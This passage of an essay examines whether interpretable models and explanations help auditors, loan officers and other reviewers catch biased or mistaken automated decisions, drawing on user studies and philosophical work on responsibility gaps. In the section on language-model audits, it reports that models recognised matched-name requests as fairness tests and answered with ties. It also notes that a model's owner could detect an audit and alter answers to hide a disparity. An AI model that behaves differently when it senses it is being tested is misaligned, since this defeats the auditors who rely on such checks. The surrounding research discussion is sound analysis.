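The design of the display affected how people judged the same model. Kaufman and colleagues made two versions of one display. The more complex version let people open charts showing how the result would change with each input, while the simpler one left out the charts and the axes. People who saw the complex version noticed less bias and trusted the model more, although they understood it almost equally well. The effects were small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. Still, a bank that chose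 the display could make a biased model look somewhat fairer without changing the model or saying anything false.

Participants had an easier task than the mortgage auditor because the displays listed sex as an input. Some participants thought even a fairer version of the model was discriminatory, apparently because they could see sex and age listed. The study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a postcode as a proxy for race.

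### Audits of language models

Auditors usually test language models by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which is chosen to suggest a particular race or gender. Some audits have found that models favour minority applicants, and others that models penalise them. An earlier study of charitable aid offered a possible explanation. It found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

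Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

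Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. This was nearly twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the effect of order was larger. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could therefore mistake an effect of order for racial bias. To prevent this, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the order so that each group appeared equally often in each place on the list.

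The ordinary matched test failed in a different way. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also declared a tie every time the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties may just reflect that the applications were otherwise the same. Either way, the ties tell an auditor nothing about how a model ranks real applicants, who differ in many respects at once. Vohra and Ravikiran had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality to get a usable result.

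The researchers nearly mistook a difference between applications for racial bias. A change in the wording of the request seemed to shift the models against applicants with black names by 0.32 points, but the black and white names in that part of the study had been attached to different applications. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

These results do not show that the models are free of discrimination. The lending tests were too imprecise to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, and names are a weak signal of race. A bank that cites such an audit in its defence should have to show that the auditor gave the model the same type of request as the bank does. For example, if the bank's loan officers see applicants in ranked lists, a test in which the model rates applicants one at a time is poor evidence.

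### Whether testing results is enough

Someone who accepts all of this might still say that a model doesn't need to be readable, because applicants are harmed by its decisions, and testing measures those directly. Testing also works on models that are too complex to read, and in Amsterdam it revealed a bias that nobody could have seen by looking at the 15 inputs.

But testing covers only the groups and cases that somebody decides to test. Amsterdam did not check whether its model treated parents differently, and outsiders discovered that it did. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 groups, which would have left about six of the pilot's applications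 for each. Caruana similarly argues that even if researchers could remove the asthma pattern from the pneumonia networks, they would not know what other bad patterns remained.

Better testing methods can narrow the gap. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), Ajarra and Basu propose a method that uses a model's earlier answers to choose the next test cases, so that an auditor can find where the differences between groups are largest. The auditor still has to name the groups in advance. The model's owner might also recognise the audit and change some answers to hide a disparity, and the method tolerates only limited tampering. A bank that has disclosed a decision tree would find it harder to change answers, because any applicant could check her result against the tree.

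An auditor who reads a tree can see how it treats every possible applicant, including those nobody thought to test, but not how many people a rule affects or who they are. She can, however, use the tree to decide which applications to investigate. In the mortgage case, she would know to send the bank paired applications with incomes below four times the repayments, and to ask for the records of real applicants in that range.

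## How people use and ignore explanations

An auditor may spend weeks on a model, but a loan officer who works with it has only a few minutes to accept or override its recommendation on each application. She sees the recommendation on a screen, perhaps with an explanation next to it. Some laws require a human reviewer like her, but she protects applicants only if she catches the model's mistakes. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help reviewers do that.

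### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is how readily someone follows advice. A loan officer may distrust the model and still follow it because she has forty files to finish by five o'clock. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

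Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications. The officer might handle them in any of these ways:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| An explanation that persuades her | 72 | 4 | 88 | 76 |
| An explanation that helps her spot errors | 72 | 16 | 76 | 88 |
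| She signs everything unread | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the reviewer's agreement with the model by 18 points. It also raises the number of correct decisions, because most of the advice she newly accepts is right. But she now catches only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10, and the bank would do better if she stopped reviewing altogether. The helpful explanation produces less agreement but far better decisions, so a bank that measured only agreement would choose the persuasive one by mistake.

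Few studies have measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results, going back to 2018, and found 22 papers that had. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance, such as adding explanations, improved it in seven of the papers, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices.

### Pricing apartments with the model in view

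*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people. In its experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the aid of a model that computed a weighted sum. One version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those weights and added six more inputs, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

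Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, but everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers picked apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end, so differences in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these were ordinary. The last two, a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom apartment with three, were included because the model would overprice them. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms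 of the three-bathroom apartment, which had room for only one or two people.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model understood it in the sense that they were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better by copying it.

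More surprisingly, on the three-bathroom apartment, which was one of the traps, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. On the other trap, the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, but those who saw the weights estimated the real price less accurately. A separate group that had no model did best on that apartment.

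Three more experiments followed, each with new participants:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct large errors less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before hearing of the model | No |
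| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

### Too many numbers to notice the bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was information overload, since a screen full of weights may distract people from the odd apartment itself. The other was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess at the model's prediction. People who saw the weights guessed the prediction accurately, so they had an inflated figure in front of them. People who could not see the weights guessed too low because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and the low figure then helped them.

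The third experiment gave everyone a different anchor. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model, a quantity known as the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice was about the same for the clear two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Attributing the hidden model's predictions to a "human expert" instead of a model also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected the large errors as well as everyone else.

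That experiment removed the old anchor but also made people look closely at each apartment beforehand, so it could not separate the two causes. The fourth experiment removed only the anchor, by dropping the guessing step. Again, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated predictions, so anchoring cannot fully explain the effect. Half the participants also saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates and essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

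This fits the overload account. So does a pattern that the researchers noticed afterwards in the first two experiments. The eight-input model with visible weights, which displayed the most numbers, produced the worst results on every measure for ordinary apartments. But the warning would also have helped if the weights had reassured people instead of distracting them. Someone who sees a careful-looking sum may assume it includes everything relevant until they read a warning that it doesn't.

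The researchers saw from the model's weights that it would overprice extra bathrooms, and they built the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. Participants had the same weights in front of them but missed the problem. The researchers had time to look for faults, while the participants were trying to price apartments. Similarly, someone found the pneumonia model's asthma rule by reading the rules as a whole before any patient depended on them. A bank might therefore gain more from having an expert read its decision tree once, before use, than from printing the tree beside every application.

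The results may not apply to loan officers. The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee regardless of their accuracy. The model was a weighted sum, whereas the path through a small decision tree shows two or three conditions instead of eight weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list decision trees, expert users and judicial decisions among the cases where the results might differ.

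### Explanations as persuasion

Recent experiments with language models have found that people become more willing to agree with the model but no better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that matched the verdict of three car experts 75% of the time. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Others saw written explanations, or both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

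| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The fullest display mainly made people more likely to agree with advice, which helps when the advice is usually right. It raised correct decisions by five points, but people who saw it also rejected wrong advice less often, and they could have reached 75% by agreeing every time. The display would have looked like a success if Mishra and colleagues had reported only the last column.

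People rejected wrong advice significantly less often when they were shown the separate verdicts. Explanations led people to accept right advice more often, and any drop in how often they rejected wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. This modestly favours explanations, though there was no sign in the experiment that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

Participants also treated agreement between the two verdicts as evidence that the advice was right. They followed the advice more when they could see that the photographs and the technical details pointed the same way, but seeing a conflict made no difference to their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not make the advice more reliable. In a real system, a conflict may well indicate a mistake, in which case participants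 would have been ignoring the more useful of the two signals.

An explanation can persuade people even if it contains nothing about how the model decided. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately discriminatory model from the records of 20,000 people who had taken the US bar exam in the 1990s. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass, using no other information. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

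Correll and colleagues showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates, with the model's prediction for each. One group saw little else except the name of a prestigious university whose computer scientists had supposedly developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and short profiles of three similar candidates. The researchers call this sort of material "trust junk", meaning that it looks informative but does not help anyone assess the model.

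The data was all correct, but the way it was selected was misleading. The charts covered characteristics that the model never used. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model would fail every Black man.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust in it than the group that saw least. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher rate than in the groups that saw more. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

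The exact figures are uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. People given more information rated fairness between races significantly higher, but their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The direction is the same as in Kaufman and colleagues' test of loan displays, where people noticed less bias when they could open more charts.

The study is a warning against adding too much detail to explanations, but it is not evidence against interpretable models, because no group saw how the model worked. The whole model fits in one sentence, "if the candidate is a Black man, predict failure," and a reader who saw it could hardly miss the problem.

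### Clinicians, judges and caseworkers

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 457 hospital clinicians used written cases to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some of this group also saw heat maps of the X-rays as explanations for the predictions.

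Without a model, clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by about 11 percentage points. With heat maps, the drop was about 9 points, but the difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance. An accurate model raised performance by about 3 points, or 4 with heat maps. The biased predictions therefore hurt performance more than the accurate ones helped, and medical training did not enable clinicians to use the explanations to protect themselves from bad advice.

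Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of such experiments, with similar results. The first, which Vaccaro and colleagues published in 2024, covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a person may improve with AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. The second found that people did better with AI assistance than without it, but that adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement.

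Outside the laboratory, people sometimes take little notice of algorithmic advice. In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based risk score with a published formula, before deciding on bail. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that receiving the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The formula is simple enough to work out by hand, but that clarity can't affect decisions much if the score itself barely does.

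Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide a more encouraging example. They use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the records in 2020 and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This appropriate reliance did not depend on an explanation of the score. Staff could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records, information that the people pricing apartments and buying cars largely lacked.

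This evidence deserves weight because hotline staff were making decisions in real cases, with a child's safety at stake. But it comes from one county's records, not a randomised comparison. Staff might also have found it harder to reject a score that was wrong for a subtler reason than a fault in the data.

### Explanations for the person judged

People usually receive an explanation of a decision about them after it has been made, when they can only accept or contest it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research with Trinity College Dublin, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and some received no explanation.

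On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of the process, and to 4.33 after an explanation of the outcome. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the rise in trust to a feeling of being treated with respect.

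The school presents this as good news for courts, and litigants can reasonably want respect. But a general explanation of how the AI works doesn't show whether the AI was right in a particular case. Such an explanation still reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the outcome. On these figures, a court could discourage appeals by giving every losing party a well-written leaflet about how the AI works.

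Whether fewer appeals would be desirable depends on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes their practical value in correcting errors from their value in respecting litigants' dignity. Suppose a court wrongly rules against 10 of 100 people, and without explanations 60 of the 100 would appeal, including 6 of those 10. If explanations raise trust and reduce all appeals by a third, 40 people appeal, including 4 of the 10, so two more wrong rulings go unappealed.

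If an explanation helped litigants correct errors, they would appeal fewer correct rulings and more mistaken ones. An experiment could test this by giving people both kinds of ruling, with enough evidence to tell them apart. Asking people how they would feel about an imagined ruling cannot test it, and their answers are a weak guide to what somebody does after losing custody of a child or the right to stay in a country.

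People can also accept an unwelcome decision for reasons that have little to do with how a model works. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Bakker and Kubin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people encountered group decisions that went against their stated preferences. Exploring a visualisation of other participants' experiences and beliefs raised people's trust in the process and their sense that it was legitimate. They had learned why others wanted the outcome, but a refused borrower needs a different kind of reason.

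Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affect the people whose cases go through them. Evaluations there tended to measure efficiency and task performance. The review warns that a tool can pass such tests even if no one has measured its effects on fairness or on people's understanding of their own cases.

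### When explanations help

The hotline case suggests one condition, that the reviewer can check the advice easily. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they had an explanation. Small trees are easy to check. If the bank's tree refuses an applicant because she paid late and her repayments would exceed a third of her income, the loan officer can compare both facts with the file in a couple of minutes. If a SHAP report lists late payments as contributing 3.5 points, the officer can check that the payments were late, but she can't use the file to check whether 3.5 is right.

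Officers can only partly check the reasons that language models write. An officer can easily check a complaint that the application lacks a payslip, and doing so would be worthwhile, since Rastogi found that about a third of such specific complaints were false. But even a correct fact may have played no part in the decision, and she cannot tell from the file whether it did. In her thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats an explanation's persuasiveness, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities that need separate tests.

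A reviewer may also do better if she forms her own opinion first. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights no longer put people at a disadvantage when they had priced the apartments beforehand, though other details of the experiment also changed. Mishra and colleagues cite a related technique, cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. It reduces overreliance but takes more effort, and a bank that bought a model to save time may not want its officers to assess every application twice.

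People's first opinions also become less independent of a model as they practice with it. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the model for each apartment before they moved on to the next. Those with the clear two-input model soon gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned its weights. A loan officer who has used the same simple tree for a year may likewise apply its rules in her head and mistake the result for an independent opinion. Readable models have this drawback to a greater degree than black boxes.

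Warnings about unusual cases also helped, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A bank would need a way to find its own unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model for this. A bank that uses a decision tree could find rare combinations of features more easily, by flagging any application that ends in a leaf with very few past loans. This would miss an applicant who is unusual in a way the tree doesn't test, such as one whose late payments all date from a month in hospital.

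People need time to think and some reason to disagree if they are to make use of an explanation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as usually unintentional. Skilled people accept plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them, and organisations encourage this when they treat a system as authoritative. One of the paper's examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could easily have looked up the cases, so their mistake shows that being able to check a system's output is not enough to prevent overreliance.

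Incentives can be harder to fix than displays. For example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a career incentive to let the machine's decision stand. Staff don't always give in to such pressure, and hotline staff overrode wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor. But an officer who has forty files and a manager who questions every override will probably learn to accept the machine's decisions.

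If her agreement rate were high, the bank could not tell whether the model was good or she had stopped checking its recommendations. It could find out by occasionally giving her files with recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many she sends back.

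## Does an opaque model excuse the people who use it?

A loan officer who wrongly refuses a loan on a model's recommendation may say that she couldn't have known it was a mistake, because nobody can interpret the model. The directors who bought the model may say the same. If these excuses are valid, the bank has harmed someone and nobody is to blame.

### Three banks and one applicant

Suppose three banks refuse a woman the same loan. A fourth lends her the money, and she repays it in full. The first three banks all used models that rated her a higher risk because, as a student, she had lived in a district where many borrowers defaulted after a factory closed. She never worked at the factory, and its closure was irrelevant to whether she would repay.

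The banks differ only in their models:

- The tree bank uses a small decision tree, which includes a question about past addresses.
- The network bank uses a large neural network that learned the same pattern from similar records. Nobody can read it.
- The explanation bank uses the same network, along with software that produces after-the-fact explanations. The software reports that the main reasons for this refusal were her income and debts, which is not faithful to what the network computed.

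Each bank tested its model on old loans before using it and found that the model would have refused 5% of the borrowers who had repaid. None of the models has changed since.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that nobody is responsible in cases like the network bank's. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
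2. Nobody can control or foresee the particular outputs of a machine that learns its own rules.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm that such an output causes.

With ordinary products, control passes from the maker to the user. Everyone knows what a candle does, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale and no one could have predicted what it would do that day.

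A bank that uses a decision tree can't argue that its model's opacity excuses it. Matthias says that people can inspect and correct a system at any time if it stores its knowledge as explicit rules. With a neural network, they can't see what information it contains or, more importantly in his view, what is missing.

Only part of Matthias's argument applies to a bank that uses a neural network. The lift in Matthias's example keeps learning, so yesterday's tests may not describe what it does today. The bank's network doesn't change until someone retrains it, so its test results remain true until then. Matthias also assumes that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as planetary exploration or traffic control. But a bank can often find a readable model that predicts defaults about as well as the network does.

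### Control over the choice to use a model

A common reply is that people have control earlier, when they decide to use the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. *The Start Button Problem* concludes that the commander had enough control to be blamed because they chose to activate the weapon, even though they didn't choose the victim.

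However, choosing to use an opaque model can't be enough on its own to make someone blameworthy. A driver whose car has a hidden brake defect also chose to start the engine. Blame also depends on what the person knew when making the choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) include this condition in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. In their view, a manager who puts a self-driving car on public roads, knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, may deserve blame for a crash that nobody foresaw. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time it crashes, but could have decided not to drink or not to drive.

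The network bank's directors knew that nobody could explain how the network reached its decisions. They also had reason to know that models trained on old loans can pick up patterns that are irrelevant to new applicants. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they did about this. If they paid an auditor to send in pairs of applications that differed only in address, and acted on the results, they took the risk seriously. If they never tested for such patterns, "we couldn't have known" is a poor excuse, because they chose not to check.

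The loan officer, however, didn't choose the network and may have had no power to test it, so this reply mostly moves the blame from her to the people above her.

### Foreseeing how many, but not who

The directors could also foresee more than Matthias's second premise suggests. Suppose 8,000 people who would repay apply to each bank every year. At an error rate of 5%, each bank will refuse about 400 of them. The directors can't name those people in advance, but they know there will be some.

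Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. But people who impose risks on others seldom know whom they will hurt. A factory owner who knows that his chimney will make one neighbour in a thousand ill can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which one.

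Foreseeing a harm doesn't make someone blameworthy for it. Every lender, for example, refuses some people who would have repaid. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think society can accept such failures if the technology reduces risk overall and its builders make the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible.

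Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they argue that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about what was reasonable.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group, which a careful bank would want to know about. Suppose 200 of the 8,000 good borrowers have lived in the factory district, and the model refuses 160 of them. It then refuses 240 of the other 7,800, or about 3%. Directors who know only the 5% figure can foresee 400 mistakes, but not that the model wrongly refuses 80% of the good borrowers from one district. The bank could have discovered this by breaking down its test results by district, which doesn't require reading the network.

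### What each bank could have known

| | By reading the model | By testing the model | From the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree bank | That it penalises people from the district | That it makes many more mistakes about them | – |
| Network bank | Almost nothing | The same | – |
| Explanation bank | Almost nothing | The same | A false account of this refusal |

The bank that used the decision tree cannot offer the excuse that its model was opaque, only that nobody examined it. Anyone who read the tree could have asked why it included those addresses, and an officer who knew the area might have remembered the factory.

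The bank that uses a decision tree has a duty to examine it because the bank's decisions can harm people who have no say in how it makes them, not because the tree is readable. It would have the same duty with any other model. A readable model makes the duty much easier to fulfil, so missing a fault in a tree because nobody spent an afternoon reading it is worse than missing the same fault in a network after months of careful testing.

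If the duty depended on readability, a bank could escape it by buying a model nobody can read. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people have less incentive to prevent harm when they can legitimately avoid blame for it. Opacity should therefore excuse the bank with the neural network only if it had a good reason to use an opaque model and tested it as well as it reasonably could.

The explanation bank is a harder case. Its loan officer read a plausible reason for the refusal, and unless someone had taught her how unreliable such reasons can be, she had little cause to doubt it. She may have a better excuse than the officer at the network bank, who knew that she didn't know why the model had refused the applicant. The directors have less of an excuse, because researchers had shown by 2022 that popular explanation methods often contradict one another. They should have checked the software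 before letting staff rely on it. The bank also wronged the applicant by giving a false reason.

Several people may be involved in a bank's refusal, though the discussion so far has treated each bank as one person. At the tree bank, an outside firm may have supplied the address data, a programmer trained the tree, a committee approved it after seeing its error rate, and an officer signed the refusal. Each may have a fair excuse. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that companies and bureaucracies created such gaps in responsibility long before AI. They argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close them. A few specialists may come to understand a system only long after it has done harm, and a manager who knowingly takes a reckless risk can deserve blame even if no one ever explains the system.

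### Having to answer without being to blame

Suppose that the network bank did take every reasonable precaution. It compared its network with readable models, found them much less accurate, and tested for differences between districts. It missed this pattern because few of its test cases came from the factory district. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this would leave other kinds of responsibility in place, because "responsibility" covers at least four things:

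| Kind of responsibility | What it means | How a gap could arise in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, given what one intended, knew or controlled | Everyone involved has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The officer can't tell the applicant why the bank refused her |
| Public accountability | Explaining the actions of a public body to a forum | A state-owned lender can't justify its refusals because a contractor keeps the model secret |
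| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Nobody at the bank thinks that checking the model is their job |

Matthias's argument is about culpability, or who deserves blame. Some philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that there is any gap to worry about. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps exist but argues that some are welcome, and that being able to embrace them is one of the advantages of autonomous machines. A gap can also do damage by affecting whom people blame in practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the concern that people with no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

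Even if nobody is to blame, the bank that uses a neural network still owes the applicant an answer. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, quotes a principle of the Association for Computing Machinery, a US professional body, that institutions should be responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when they can't explain in detail how the algorithms made them. Without interpreting the network's weights, the bank could tell the applicant why it chose a network, what tests it ran and how often the network makes mistakes, and it could offer to look at her file again.

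A bank may deny that it owes a customer an explanation for an automated decision. Johnson, who starts from Bovens's definition of accountability, thinks such a disagreement doesn't show that accountability is absent, because accountability is a social practice that people sometimes create by demanding explanations organisations don't yet believe they owe. Johnson complains that the debate has concentrated on opacity and neglected who must answer to whom.

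The tree bank failed in its active responsibility. Anyone there could have read the tree, but reading it was nobody's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose that organisations design their systems so that, for every important action, at least one person understands what the system can and can't do and knows that others may hold them to account for that action. A bank could name such a person for each model. That person would need an afternoon and some knowledge of the area at the tree bank, and a budget for testing at the network bank.

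### The case for models that work but nobody can explain

Some philosophers think the bank that uses a neural network needs no excuse as long as its model is accurate enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out several versions of this view. London defended one for medicine in 2019. Doctors have often used treatments that worked without understanding why, and he sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

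The network bank could make a similar argument. Suppose its loan officers refused 8% of good borrowers, or 640 a year, before it adopted the network. With the network, the bank refuses 400. The applicant was unlucky, but 240 more good borrowers now get loans each year. A critic who wants to remove the network has to explain to those borrowers why a readable reason matters more than their loans.

This is a strong argument if the figures are right, but lenders seldom have evidence as good as a drug trial's. A trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The bank tested its network on old loans, so it learned nothing about the people its officers had refused. Old records also supported the pneumonia model's dangerous rule about asthma. London's standard therefore requires better testing than most lenders carry out.

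A patient also usually wants the same thing as her doctor, can ask about side effects and can stop taking the drug. The applicant has no such choice, and the bank mainly wants to avoid losses. London's claim is limited to fields where people don't understand the causes. Much of medicine may be like that, but anyone who knew about the factory could have explained the defaults in that district.

Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, think people can trust a system if it is reliable in a broad sense, which includes how experts built and maintain it and whether its outputs make sense given what experts know. A system meant to detect criminals from their faces would fail this standard even if it scored well on a test, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality. The factory rule should fail too. But an expert who sees that the network receives past addresses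 can't tell from this how it uses them.

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people often use good advice badly. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort.

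These studies show that the network bank can't assume its decisions will be as accurate as its network. They don't show that explanations would solve the problem, and experiments with explanations have mostly been disappointing. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short, and recommends giving AI a role in which a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the model. For example, the bank's officers could decide each case themselves, and the network could pick out refusals for a colleague to check.

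Knowing the real reason for a decision can also help a reviewer apply her own knowledge. An officer at the tree bank who grew up near the factory could see the question about addresses and realise that it made no sense for this applicant. The same officer at the network bank would not know that her knowledge was relevant. At the explanation bank, she would check the applicant's income and debts, find the figures correct and approve the refusal.

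### Whether critics apply a double standard

Defenders of opaque models also accuse their critics of a double standard, because nobody can read a loan officer's mind either. An officer might refuse the applicant because of her accent and write "existing debts" on the form. Matthias makes a related point in a footnote, where he writes that exams and psychological tests exist because people can't look into one another's heads and have to infer what is there from behaviour.

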